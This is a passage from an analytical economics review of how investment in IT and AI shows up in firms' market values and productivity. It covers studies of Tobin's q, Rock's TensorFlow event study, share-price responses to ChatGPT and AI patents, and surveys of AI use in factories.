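Babina and colleagues' data end in 2018, so they would miss a productivity gain that arrived in 2021. A share price may reflect such a gain before it happens. Suppose a retailer redesigns its warehouses around AI forecasts, and investors expect this to add $10 million a year to its profits from the fourth year onwards. If they want a return of 8% a year, those future profits are worth about $99 million to them now. During the first three years, a researcher might find a return in the share price but would find none in output.

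This method works even if investors misprice some firms, as long as their errors are unrelated to talent. Random errors in share prices make the estimate less precise, but they don't shrink it the way random errors in measuring talent do. If investors are too optimistic about technology companies, however, firms with many engineers will be overpriced and the engineers will look more valuable than they are. Controlling for the year removes the effect of a boom that lifts all shares equally, but not of one that mostly lifts technology shares.

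The method also assumes enough competition that none of the market value is monopoly profit.

### Ten dollars of value for a dollar of computers

Hitt and colleagues applied the market-value equation to about 1,000 large American companies, using a telephone survey that recorded the computers at some 25,000 of the companies' sites between 1987 and 1997. Each dollar of computers was associated with more than $10 of market value. Tambe and colleagues ran a similar regression on data from 1987 to 1998 and estimated $12 of market value per dollar of computers, compared with $1.67 for buildings and machinery and $1.08 for other recorded assets. The $12 estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

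The computers are more likely to be the visible part of a much larger project than the source of a tenfold return, because firms would have kept buying computers until a gain that large was gone. In slides for an OECD webinar, Rock gives the example of a company that installs a system to run its finances, stock and orders from one database. It might spend $10 million on hardware and software and another $100 million on reorganising its work.

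Suppose investors value the finished project at exactly the $110 million it cost. If only the $10 million appears in the data, the regression will show $11 of market value per dollar of IT, although the shareholders have gained nothing beyond what they put in. More generally:

coefficient on IT = price of IT + price of hidden assets × hidden dollars per dollar of IT

If a firm spends $10 on hidden assets for each $1 of visible assets, and investors value every dollar of both at $1, the coefficient is 11. It is also 11 if the firm spends only $5 on hidden assets and investors value each of those dollars at $2. In the second case shareholders gain $5, because $6 of spending has become $11 of market value. The coefficient alone therefore can't show whether a firm invested a lot or invested profitably.

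Hitt and colleagues had some evidence that hidden assets were responsible. Saunders (2011), in *Essays on Information Technology and Intangible Capital*, reports that the coefficient on computers alone fell significantly when Hitt and colleagues added a measure of how firms organised their work, combined with computers. Saunders also cites a more extreme case, in which Anderson, Banker and Ravindran found that each dollar spent on fixing the year-2000 date bug was associated with $30 to $40 of market value. They attributed this to firms improving their organisation and supply chains at the same time.

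### Accounting for the other nine dollars

Saunders tried to measure the hidden spending directly. He used an MIT survey that asked IT managers at 130 listed American firms what their firms spent from 2003 to 2006 on hardware, software, outside and in-house IT services, and IT training. Hardware made up only about 12.5% of the total. He turned each firm's annual spending into a stock of assets, allowing for depreciation, and ran the market-value regression with narrow and broad definitions of IT.

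When he counted only hardware, he again found more than $10 of market value per dollar, but the figure was close to $1 when he counted all IT assets. The average firm had $45 million of hardware and $563 million of total IT assets, 12.5 times as much, so a hardware coefficient above 10 is about what one would expect if all the IT assets together were worth roughly what they cost.

This is the best direct evidence that computers were a proxy for other spending. It rests on some rough assumptions, such as that half of firms' spending on in-house IT services creates new software and the rest goes to maintenance and administration. But some of these assumptions would have to be badly wrong for the estimated return to be anywhere near tenfold again.

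Some firms got more value from their IT than others. Saunders scored firms on their management, staffing and use of IT, and found that firms at least 1.5 standard deviations above average were worth 30% to 55% more than firms at least that far below it. In a revised version published in 2016, Saunders and Brynjolfsson found a premium of 45% to 76% among 127 firms. If the scores follow a bell curve, each extreme group contains only about nine of these firms. Well-run firms may also be both better at IT and more valuable for reasons unrelated to IT.

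### Inferring digital capital from technical staff

Few firms disclose what they spend on training and redesign, so Saunders's approach is hard to extend to other firms and years. Tambe and colleagues instead inferred digital capital from the number of IT workers a firm employed. They counted people with IT job titles in LinkedIn employment histories, adjusted the counts for the kinds of workers who tend not to use the site, and built a series from 1987 to 2016. IT workers are a reasonable proxy because they build much of the digital capital. They may be a better proxy than hardware, since they can build new systems on old or rented machines.

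Tambe and colleagues valued each IT worker's labour at $100,000 a year. Across 5,215 firms, each dollar of IT labour was associated with about $14 of market value, or about $9 when they compared each firm only with itself. By the second estimate, one more IT worker is associated with roughly $940,000 of market value. Because a firm doesn't own its staff, Tambe and colleagues attribute most of this value to systems, processes and firm-specific training.

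They then estimated the value of digital capital in each year for the 277 firms with data in every year. For each year, they ran the regression on data from that year and the years next to it, then multiplied the coefficient on IT labour by each firm's IT staff. The average firm's digital capital was worth about $5 billion at the height of the dot-com boom, lost about half its value in the bust, and began to rise again around 2010.

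To separate price from quantity, they used a method from the economist Robert Hall. It assumes that installing new capital costs more per unit the faster a firm does it, and that firms expand until the extra cost of the last unit equals the premium investors pay for installed capital. In simplified form:

V = q × K

q = 1 + α × (K − last year's K) ÷ last year's K

V is the value of the firm's digital capital, K its quantity and q its price. α measures how steeply installation costs rise with speed, and Tambe and colleagues set it at 3 in their main illustration. With V and last year's K known, the two equations give this year's q and K. Suppose a firm starts with 100 units at a price of 1, and investors suddenly value its digital capital at 150 and keep doing so:

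| Year | Value (V) | Quantity (K) | Price (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 150 | 112 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 150 | 121 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 150 | 128 | 1.18 |

At first, most of the increase is in the price. Over time, the price falls back towards 1 and the quantity rises towards 150. If the value had dropped back to 100 in year 2, the quantity would have been only 109 and the price 0.92.

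Applied to the real data, the method gives a price of digital capital that stayed close to 1 except at the dot-com peak, and a quantity that grew over most of the period. By 2016, digital capital equaled about 25% of these firms' physical capital. (In their abstract, Tambe and colleagues call it 25% of firms' assets, which would be much more.) Halving or doubling α, or starting from different first-year quantities, changed the level but not the general path.

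Tambe and colleagues conclude that the rise in value after 2010 reflects real growth in what firms can produce. The worked example shows why the price series alone can't establish this. The equations treat any increase in value that lasts or builds up slowly as an increase in quantity, so they can't distinguish ten years of investment from ten years of growing monopoly profit or growing optimism.

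### Who owns it, and whether it produces anything

Tambe and colleagues sorted 277 firms by their 2016 market value and found that, over three decades, the top tenth had accumulated far more digital capital than the rest, while the bottom half had accumulated almost none. Digital capital per employee also rose fastest among the most valuable firms, which was not true of buildings, machinery or other recorded assets. Most of the increase in concentration occurred in one broad sector that combines information, finance, property and professional services. The 277 firms exclude Google, Amazon and Facebook, which did not exist in 1987. The gap was even wider in the larger sample that includes newer companies.

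Some of this comes from the study's design. Sorting firms by their value in the final year selects the most successful ones in hindsight, and those firms will have hired more of most kinds of staff. The regression also gives one coefficient for all firms in a given year, so two banks with equal numbers of IT staff get the same value of digital capital even if one spent a decade on a failed system. The study's measure is therefore close to the concentration of IT staff, weighted by the market value of IT staff at the average firm.

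The productivity results are a more independent check on whether digital capital is real. In a production function that already included ordinary capital, labour and computers, doubling digital capital was associated with about 2.4% more value added. For 1997 to 2000 the figure was about 6.7%, though only borderline significant. Digital capital was most strongly linked to productivity about two years later (three, in the abstract). The link was also stronger when measured over longer periods, with the elasticity rising from 0.005 over one year to 0.026 over ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found the same pattern for computers.

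But these regressions stop around 2000, when the data on computers became unreliable. So there is no productivity test for the years after 2010, when Tambe and colleagues think quantities rather than prices drove up values.

*IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the digital capital study, found that AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. Rock's slides describe AI-related digital capital as having high prices but low quantities. This pattern would be expected at the start of a J-curve, but also in a bubble. Tambe still listed the study as a working paper in 2026, and its estimates end six years before ChatGPT.

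### Three readings of a high valuation

In August 2010 Google was worth more than $160 billion, Saunders notes, but had only $40 billion of assets on its balance sheet. The other $120 billion could have been unrecorded intangible capital, expected monopoly profit or a mistake by investors, the same three explanations that apply to any high Tobin's q. They have different consequences, which gives researchers something to test:

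| Source of the high value | Past spending on training, software and redesign | Profit margins over cost | Later physical output from the same recorded inputs | Later returns to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive intangibles | High | Enough to repay that spending | Rises | Normal |
| Market power | May be low | Higher than that | Little change | Normal |
| Mispricing | May be low | Ordinary | Little change | Poor |

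Saunders's study tested IT against the spending column, and IT passed. Chiu and colleagues found higher markups, which fit the market-power row. Output is harder to use because most firm data record revenue instead, which market power can also raise.

Shareholder returns are the natural test for mispricing, and they have not always pointed to overvaluation. Saunders cites a study by Baruch Lev in which the companies with the most R&D capital had the highest risk-adjusted returns between 1983 and 2000, which suggests that investors had undervalued them. But the test is very weak over any practical waiting period. If a group of AI shares is 30% overpriced and the excess disappears evenly over ten years, annual returns will be about 2.6 percentage points lower. When the group's returns typically vary by 25 points from year to year, ten years of data can estimate the average annual return only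 to within about 15 points either way.

Economists raised both rival explanations when Brynjolfsson presented the digital capital work by Tambe and colleagues at a seminar. Neil Thompson of MIT asked why a share price should reflect the value of digital capital and not just the supply of and demand for shares. Shang-Jin Wei of Columbia asked how changes in market structure would affect the measurements. Hall's method cannot resolve Wei's question because it assumes competitive markets, and it can resolve Thompson's only for booms that end.

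### AI share prices in late 2026

Mispricing is a concern again. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes repeated swings since July in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings, and lists the valuations of risky assets among the financial system's remaining weaknesses. According to CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, the Bank considers AI valuations still high after their recent sharp falls, and highly dependent on AI delivering the expected profits. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly states that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

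EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has warned that markets may overvalue the returns to AI and that profits may arrive late. Delay alone can greatly reduce a project's value. If the retailer's extra $10 million a year began in the eighth year instead of the fourth, it would be worth $73 million today instead of $99 million. An AI project can therefore lose a quarter of its value because investors expect its profits later, even if they still think the project will work.

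Both central banks also worry about circular financing. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion of sales, and investors may take those sales as a sign of independent demand. The ECB warns that such deals make underlying demand hard to gauge. For the same reason, they make it hard to use the chipmaker's market value as evidence of returns to AI.

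If share prices have been too high for several years, Hall's method will already have counted much of the excess as a larger quantity of digital capital, and anyone who extends the series to 2026 will have to deal with this. The recent swings in share prices allow a partial check. A researcher could run the same regression on prices from just before and just after one of the falls. A firm's AI staff hardly changes in a month, so any difference between the two coefficients would come from investors' expectations.

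## Share-price responses to TensorFlow, ChatGPT and AI patents

Several researchers have estimated how much investors value AI by comparing the share prices of the firms most exposed to a sudden event with those of other firms. Rock studied Google's decision to release its deep-learning toolkit, TensorFlow, for free. Others have studied the release of ChatGPT, the granting of AI patents and companies' announcements of AI spending.

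### How TensorFlow made a skill cheaper

Google developed TensorFlow for its own use from an internal project begun in 2011, and released it as free software on 9 November 2015. Free deep learning toolkits such as Theano, Caffe and Torch already existed, but TensorFlow was simpler and more stable. It ran on anything from a phone to a large group of machines, and engineers could use it from Python, which many already knew. TensorFlow made it possible for ordinary software engineers to learn deep learning, which had been a rare specialism.

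Outsiders had expected Google to keep TensorFlow to itself, so other firms had little chance to hire or invest before its release. The effect on skills came quickly. LinkedIn members began adding deep learning to their profiles much faster in late 2015, and Google searches for the subject rose at about the same time.

Rock's model of what this does to share prices begins with the workers. Learning is cheaper for abler people, so there is a level of ability, θ*, at which it only just pays:

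extra pay for the skill = c ÷ θ*

Here c is the cost of learning the skill for someone of average ability, whose θ is 1. Suppose the skill raises pay by $20,000 and c is $30,000. Only people with a θ of at least 1.5 will learn it. If TensorFlow halves c, everyone with a θ of at least 0.75 will. The new supply of skilled workers then reduces the extra pay, so somewhat fewer people learn the skill than the 0.75 cutoff implies.

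Now take a firm that has already built a fraud-detection system and needs 20 deep-learning engineers to run it. If investors expect the extra pay for these engineers to fall by $20,000 a year, the firm saves $400,000 a year, which is worth $5 million today at a discount rate of 8%. A firm without such a system saves nothing, because it would first have to pay to build one. Rock likens the first firm's gain to refinancing an old investment on better terms. In simplified form:

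extra gain of firms with AI = fall in the price of AI skills × AI skills already in use

His model also allows for the possibility that TensorFlow made firms more productive. If it did, the firms' other skills and assets should also become more valuable, which he can test.

### The gain per 1% more AI skills

Rock used quarterly data on listed firms from 2014 to 2017, leaving out Google, and estimated a difference-in-differences regression. In simplified form:

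V = β₁ × assets + β₂ × education + β₃ × log(AI) + β₄ × log(AI) × After + firm and quarter effects

V is market value, education measures the staff's total years of schooling, and AI is the number of AI skills that staff list on LinkedIn, plus one so that firms with none stay in the data. After is 1 once Google released TensorFlow and 0 before. Rock also controlled for other skills, such as data science and cloud computing. β₄ measures how much the value of AI-rich firms rose relative to other firms after the release.

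His estimates of β₄ range from $722 million to $1.12 billion, or $7.2 million to $11.2 million for each 1% increase in AI skills. The lowest comes from a version that also controls for the firm's market value in the previous quarter. All the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the highest runs from about $2.6 million to $19.8 million for each 1% increase.

The paper also expresses the result as $720 million to $1.1 billion for a 100% increase in AI skills, which is too high. Doubling a number raises its natural logarithm by 0.69, not 1, so a doubling implies about $500 million to $780 million. The paper's figures apply to a 2.7-fold increase.

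The coefficient β₃ is also informative. It is negative and almost exactly cancels β₄. Leaving the controls aside, the regression implies this for a single firm:

change in V after the release = β₄ × log(AI before) + (β₃ + β₄) × change in log(AI)

If β₃ and β₄ cancel, the last term disappears, which means a firm's gain depended on the AI skills it had before the release and adding more afterwards brought almost nothing. The model predicts roughly this, since a firm that hires after the release pays the going rate for those skills.

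Rock had found something similar for engineers in general. In *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2018), he explained that each additional engineer was associated with about $854,000 more in market value, but that he could not distinguish the causal effect of adding one from zero.

### Productivity and placebo skills

Rock found no reliable link between firms' AI skills and their productivity. He takes this as evidence that market values rose because investors repriced AI investments, without firms having become more productive.

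The test provides only weak evidence. It covers just two years after TensorFlow's release, and it relates skills to productivity over the whole period rather than measuring a change at the release. Errors in the LinkedIn measure also bias the estimate towards zero. The null result is therefore consistent with both a J-curve and a bubble.

The placebo tests are more useful because they check whether a general boom in technology shares caused the gain. If it had, firms rich in other technical skills should have gained too. Rock repeated the analysis for data science, management, advertising, A/B testing (comparing two versions of a product on real users) and linear regression, an old statistical method. Deep learning jumped in value after the release, but none of these skills did. The estimates for A/B testing and linear regression rose slightly, but no more than expected from their earlier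 trend. Rock warns that the deep-learning jump may be noise, because so few people listed the skill before 2015 that its earlier value is hard to measure.

He also tested whether investors were rewarding firms whose work machine learning could take over. Each occupation had a score from 1 to 5 for how well machine learning suited its tasks, and he averaged these scores for each firm, weighting occupations by their share of its wage bill. High-scoring firms gained nothing from TensorFlow, and by late 2017 they were losing value compared with others.

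### How much depends on the largest firms

The biggest companies heavily influence a regression that measures market value in dollars. If TensorFlow had no effect and every firm's value rose by 20%, a $200 billion company with 1,000 AI skills would gain $40 billion, and a $2 billion company with ten would gain $400 million. The regression would attribute most of the difference to AI skills, unless the controls for assets and past value absorbed it.

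Rock checked this by leaving out the fifth of firms with the most AI skills. An earlier version of the study, presented in Rock's 2021 slides, did the same:

| Version | All firms | Without the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 slides | about $33m per 1% | $9.4m to $9.8m per 1% |
| 2022 paper | $7.2m to $11.2m per 1% | $3.1m to $3.3m per 1% |

In both versions the estimate drops by more than half. In the paper, the remaining estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so the true effect could plausibly be zero. Doubling AI skills at these firms would imply $210 million to $230 million.

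The drop between versions is just as large. One difference is that the slides control for the logarithm of assets, while the paper controls for assets in dollars, which accounts for more of the growth of very large companies. In the slides, the middle fifth of firms also got the biggest boost, and Rock called TensorFlow "democratizing". In the paper, the gains go mainly to a small group of firms at the top, and firms in the middle get a smaller boost that fades.

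Some drop is expected even if the effect is real, because firms with more AI in place have more to reprice. Rock also compared fixed groups of firms, using both the dollar value and the logarithm of market value, and describes the results as qualitatively similar. The evidence therefore seems stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### The $14 billion estimate

Rock's largest estimate comes from a different method, synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the comparison firms and quarters that best match the AI firms' path before the release. By this method, the 605 firms whose staff listed any AI skills gained an average of $1.6 billion each. The 60 firms with deep-learning skills gained an average of $14.3 billion each, with a 95% range of about $5 billion to $24 billion.

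The two figures imply very uneven gains. Gains averaging $14.3 billion at 60 firms total $858 billion, and gains averaging $1.6 billion at 605 firms total $968 billion. Deep learning is one of the AI skills, so the 60 firms should be among the 605. That leaves $110 billion for the other 545, or about $200 million each. The calculation is rough because the two estimates use different comparison groups, but it suggests that the typical firm with AI staff gained a small fraction of $1.6 billion.

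Savings on pay could not have produced $14.3 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, a firm would need to save $1.14 billion a year to gain that much value. If TensorFlow cut the extra pay of each specialist by $50,000 a year, each of the 60 firms would need about 23,000 specialists, or nearly 1.4 million in all. Rock cites an estimate that the United States had about 235,000 data scientists in 2016.

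Most of the gain must have come from somewhere else. Rock suggests that easier hiring made existing AI projects more profitable and revived shelved ones, which could be worth a great deal to a company with a huge stock of data. Alternatively, a few giant firms may have grown for reasons that had little to do with TensorFlow. Four firms that each added $200 billion through cloud computing, online shopping or advertising would account for $800 billion of the $858 billion. The weighting guards against this only if firms without deep-learning staff can reproduce the giants' growth, and few companies of that size had no such staff.

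### Other news, and what investors knew

Quarterly data can't separate the effect of TensorFlow from that of other events around the turn of 2016. In March 2016, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and enthusiasm for deep learning spread well beyond engineers. Rock accepts that the cause may not be TensorFlow itself. His argument requires only that some event made AI talent more abundant at about that time. Data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Google searches support this, but they equally support a burst of excitement, which would also have lifted the shares of firms known for AI.

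In his main test, the firms with AI skills showed no notable trend before TensorFlow's release, although he notes that they already tended to outperform others. Their gains also grew over the following quarters. A public surprise should move share prices within days, so a daily comparison around 9 November 2015 would better isolate TensorFlow's effect.

Investors could reprice firms with AI staff only if they knew which firms had them. By 2020 hedge funds could buy detailed data on companies' employees, but these were less common in 2015. Rock argues that investors needed only a rough idea. Fewer than half of the firms had any AI skills listed at the end of 2015, and it is easier to tell whether a company uses AI at all than whether it has 40 specialists or 60. He therefore also sorted firms into broad groups and used a yes-or-no measure of AI skills. The argument is strongest for the best-known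 companies, but their share prices also had the most other reasons to move.

### ChatGPT and exposed workforces

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) uses a much narrower window, examining which companies gained market value in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It measures a firm's exposure by how much of its existing work generative AI could speed up, rather than by its number of AI staff.

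For the study, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each of the 19,265 tasks that make up 923 American occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, and a firm's exposure is the average over its staff. For example, a firm with half its workers in an occupation scoring 60% and half in one scoring 10% has an exposure of 35%. The average for the 2,518 listed firms in the study is also 35%.

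Among the largest companies, IBM and Intuit ranked near the top, and Starbucks, Walmart and UPS near the bottom. Industry explained only 31% of the differences between firms, so most of the variation was within industries.

Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted the firms into fifths. Over 11 trading days, the most exposed fifth earned 0.44% a day more than the least exposed, or almost 5% in total. The result holds within industries, without technology firms, and after controlling for firms' own AI products, which have a separate effect on share prices. The gap did not open before the release or close afterwards, and it was wider among firms with more data. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), a conference talk by Gregor Schubert, the gap widened again when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

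That second rise matters because two weeks of share prices reflect only one event, however many firms are in the sample. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell also signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and technology shares jumped. Controls for market and industry movements remove much of that effect, though perhaps not all of it if office-based firms are more sensitive to interest rates than others in their industry.

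The 5% is also a difference between two groups of firms, so it doesn't show how much value ChatGPT added to companies as a whole. It would be the same if the exposed firms had risen by 5% with no change in the others, or if the others had fallen by 5% with no change in the exposed firms.

### Where the gain was supposed to come from

Eisfeldt and colleagues conclude that investors expected firms to save on labour. They separated each occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones, reasoning that AI is more likely to replace a worker whose core tasks it can do. Exposure through core tasks had a 75% larger effect on share prices than exposure overall. In occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher, job advertisements fell by 8% and hourly wages by 0.6% after ChatGPT's release. Exposed firms also reported higher profits, and analysts raised their earnings forecasts.

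Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, points out that analysts did not raise their sales forecasts and that the exposed firms may not have earned more revenue. This fits cost-cutting better than it fits new products. By contrast, sales and employment rose together at firms that hired AI workers in the 2010s, with no sign of higher productivity.

Exposure to AI can also threaten a company, because customers may stop buying work that AI can do. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of news about AI agents, found that share prices around an event on 24 February 2026 fell most among service vendors, whose revenue the new tools put at risk. Trading rose about as much in the comparison group as among the vendors, so increased investor attention alone does not explain the fall in the vendors' shares. A consultancy whose staff do work that AI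 can do could cut its costs by a third and still lose value if clients insisted on paying half as much.

### Exposure is not investment

A law firm whose lawyers draft documents all day has high exposure to generative AI even if it has never bought an AI tool. A mining company that builds its own driverless trucks may have low exposure despite spending heavily on AI. The share-price gain after ChatGPT therefore reflects what investors expected firms to gain from a new opportunity, net of the spending it would require, rather than a return on past spending.

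Researchers like measures of AI exposure because a successful firm can decide to spend more on AI but can't easily choose the occupations it had before ChatGPT existed. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) applies exposure scores to Canadian occupations and weights them by each firm's payroll in 2019 to 2021, so that later events can't affect the measure. The choice of score matters somewhat, as two common ones have a correlation of 0.85 across 889 occupations.

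Schubert distinguishes whether AI could help a firm from whether the firm uses it and how much it gains. He roughly estimates the potential savings by multiplying payroll by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by a 50% productivity gain. A firm with a $100 million payroll and 35% exposure could save $17.5 million a year. For the US economy, he estimates about $1 trillion a year, based on the AI models of 2023.

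Firms' use of generative AI follows their exposure to it only loosely. By the end of 2024, more exposed firms were more likely to mention the technology in job advertisements, but adoption varied a lot among firms with the same exposure. It was higher at firms with more technical staff, more managers and more complex jobs. On earnings calls, companies most often said that adoption meant hiring vendors and consultants, buying computing power, building their own models and preparing data. So investors seem to have been right that firms with data would find adoption easier, and a firm with high exposure but no technical staff may gain little of the $17.5 million.

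*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a newer measure of exposure, based on share prices. A company's "AI beta" is how closely its shares move with the amount of AI people use through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Shares with high AI betas later earned 0.6% a week more than those with low ones, or 0.34% a week more excluding weeks when laboratories released leading models. Even the smaller gap adds up to about 18% a year. A gap that size probably reflects a boom during the period rather than a normal reward for risk, so it is a poor guide to future returns.

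*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that high-beta firms increased capital spending more than other firms in the three quarters up to mid-2026, but not research spending. Investors may have correctly identified the firms with the most to gain. Those firms may also have already announced their investment plans, or their high share prices may have made it cheaper to raise money.

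### AI patents

Patents reflect investment more directly than exposure does, because a firm must pay for research before it can file for one. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied listed firms outside the software and computer-services industry between 2001 and 2023. It valued each patent by how the owner's share price responded when the patent was granted. AI patents were worth about 6% more than other patents in the same industry and field of technology.

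If an ordinary patent is worth $10 million, then an AI patent is worth $10.6 million. This 6% premium isn't the return on AI research, because Chen and colleagues control for research spending only at the level of the firm. If the average AI patent cost 10% more to produce than other patents, the firm would have done better to invent something else. The result also applies to few companies. The share of these firms that obtained AI patents fell from about 7% in 2010 to 4% in 2023, while the number of patents per firm rose from about 10 in 2001 to 50.

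The study used AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, as a sudden change. Afterwards, AI patents became 32% more valuable at the firms whose work was most exposed to AI. As with TensorFlow, an advance made elsewhere raised the value of these firms' existing capabilities.

Investors may have been slow to recognise the full value of AI patents. Chen and colleagues built a portfolio of firms with many patents and a focus on AI. It beat the return predicted by its risk by 0.32% a month when firms were weighted equally, and by 0.19% when larger firms had more weight. A similar portfolio of firms with few AI patents did not reliably beat its predicted return.

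In *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?* (2023, revised November 2025), Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues found a longer delay in the share-price response. They studied listed American firms, including technology companies, over three decades. In the first week after the patent office granted an AI patent, the owner's shares gained an average of 0.064% a day, or $6.4 million a day for a company worth $10 billion. Over the next three years or so, shares in firms with many AI patents returned about 5% a year more than their risk would predict. That compounds to nearly 16%, far more than the first week's gain.

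If that delay is real, any study that values patents by the share-price reaction in the first few days, including the one behind the 6% premium, will undervalue them. But the delay disappeared in the most recent five years. If investors had learned to value AI patents immediately, the initial reaction should have grown, but it stayed small. Share prices may now reflect the information before the patent office acts. Or AI patents may have become less valuable as they became more common, in which case the older 5% a year doesn't apply to firms patenting AI today.

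The two teams also disagree about where the value comes from. In the study of non-IT firms, a one-standard-deviation rise in the value of a firm's AI patents went with a profit margin 0.3 percentage points higher the next year, against an average of 3.2%. Market share rose by 0.5 points. Ahmadi and colleagues found a rise in profit that was no longer significant by the second year, but a longer-lasting fall in risk. A 10% increase in AI patents made profits about 7% less volatile and share prices about 2% less volatile for at least five years.

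Steadier profits can raise a firm's value even if they don't grow. A profit of $10 million a year forever is worth $125 million to investors who require an 8% annual return, and $133 million to investors who accept 7.5% because the firm is safer. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that AI makes a firm more reliable and quicker to adjust, and that a patent keeps competitors from copying the advantage. They contrast this with earlier work by Babina and colleagues, which found that firms that adopt AI without inventing it become more sensitive to market swings.

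Their causal evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of firms. They used government research tax credits as an outside source of variation and tested whether the extra research money produced more AI patents in industries whose work is more exposed to AI. But exposure varies only between industries. If tax credits also reduce risk more in, say, banking than in mining for reasons unrelated to AI, the method will attribute the difference to AI.

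### Announcements of AI spending

The most direct question is how a company's shares respond when it announces more AI spending. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to roughly double that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. If everything bought in 2025 lasted five years, those assets would need to bring in about $95 billion a year to earn an 8% return. By October 2025, spending plans mattered enough to investors that Reuters' *Analysis-Tech spending plans will test stock market's AI trade* (2025) treated one week of company updates as a test for the whole rally in AI shares.

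A share price responds only to what investors did not already expect, and only to the difference between what a project costs and what it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion announces $10 billion more spending than investors expected, and they think it will bring profits with a present value of $12 billion. The company's market value should rise by $2 billion, or 0.2%. Shares often move by more than that on days with no news, so the effect of a good investment can easily go undetected.

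Companies also tend to announce spending plans together with their quarterly results, so if the shares rise by 5%, the cause may be the profits. The usual remedy is to control for how far earnings differed from analysts' forecasts, as *AI capex guidance and stock returns* does for five large American technology firms from 2019 to 2025. Even then, investors may take a higher budget as a sign that demand exceeds what the company can supply, and the shares would rise for that reason.

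*Pengaruh Pengumuman Investasi Artificial Intelligence Terhadap Nilai Pasar Perusahaan* (Cahyadhi, 2026) examined 107 announcements of AI investment by listed Indonesian companies between 2019 and 2025. On average, their shares did no better or worse than expected from market movements. This rules out a large average gain, but not a modest one. If a company's return around an announcement typically varies by 4 percentage points for unrelated reasons, 107 announcements can measure the average only to within about 0.8 points. An average near zero could also result from good and bad projects cancelling out.

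Talking about AI does not seem to be enough to move a share price quickly. *How Do AI Focus and Management Stance Influence the Valuation…* (Kanzian and Klotzke, 2026) measured how much of S&P 500 firms' annual reports dealt with AI. Firms that wrote more about it had a higher Tobin's q, but a more positive tone brought no abnormal short-term return. The link with Tobin's q may exist only because highly valued technology companies have more AI to write about.

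## Government surveys of AI use in firms

Official surveys also cover the small and private firms that have no share price. They show AI use rising fast from a low base. *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Innovation* (Rammer, Fernández and Czarnitzki, 2022) reports that only 5.8% of German firms used AI in 2019. The share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to official figures compiled in *The Agentic Economy* (2026). In OECD countries with data, the share was 8.7% in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025.

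The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on what a survey asks and who answers it. In 2021, 22.8% of American factories used AI if one counts use in any business function, but 12.6% if one counts only particular technologies, such as machine vision. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared what European workers and firms reported for 2024. In a few combinations of country and industry, many workers used generative AI but few firms reported using AI, probably because employees had started using chatbots on their own.

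### Two surveys of American factories

The 22.8% comes from the most detailed study of this kind, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025). They worked with the US Census Bureau to add AI questions to a compulsory survey of factories for 2021, and had data on about 28,500 plants with 170 workers on average. For earlier years, they linked a Census survey of firms covering 2017 to 2012 and 2017 production records for about 55,000 manufacturers.

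The 2021 questionnaire, which predates ChatGPT, defined AI as a system that learns from its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Plant managers reported whether they used it in six activities, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used specific technologies, such as AI-enabled robots. A separate question covered predictive analytics, which 65% of plants used.

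The researchers coded each answer as 1 for yes or 0 for no, divided it by its standard deviation, summed the results and rescaled the total to have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rarer uses more weight. A yes adds 4.6 points to the raw total for a use reported by 5% of plants and 2.5 points for one reported by 20%.

### A small loss on average

Factories with more AI produce more, but mostly because they are bigger. When McElheran and colleagues controlled only for other data tools, one standard deviation more AI was associated with about 10% more value added. Controlling for size, industry, IT and energy use cut this to 0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. After they added management practices, staff education, plant age and capital, AI was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, and it was the control for capital that made the difference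 measurable. Plants that use AI also own more machinery, so researchers without good data on machinery will attribute some of its output to AI.

The loss is barely distinguishable from zero. It is the loss per standard deviation of AI use, not the gap between users and non-users. With 22.8% of plants using AI, the average user can score at most about 2.4 standard deviations above the average non-user, so the average user was at most about 3% less productive.

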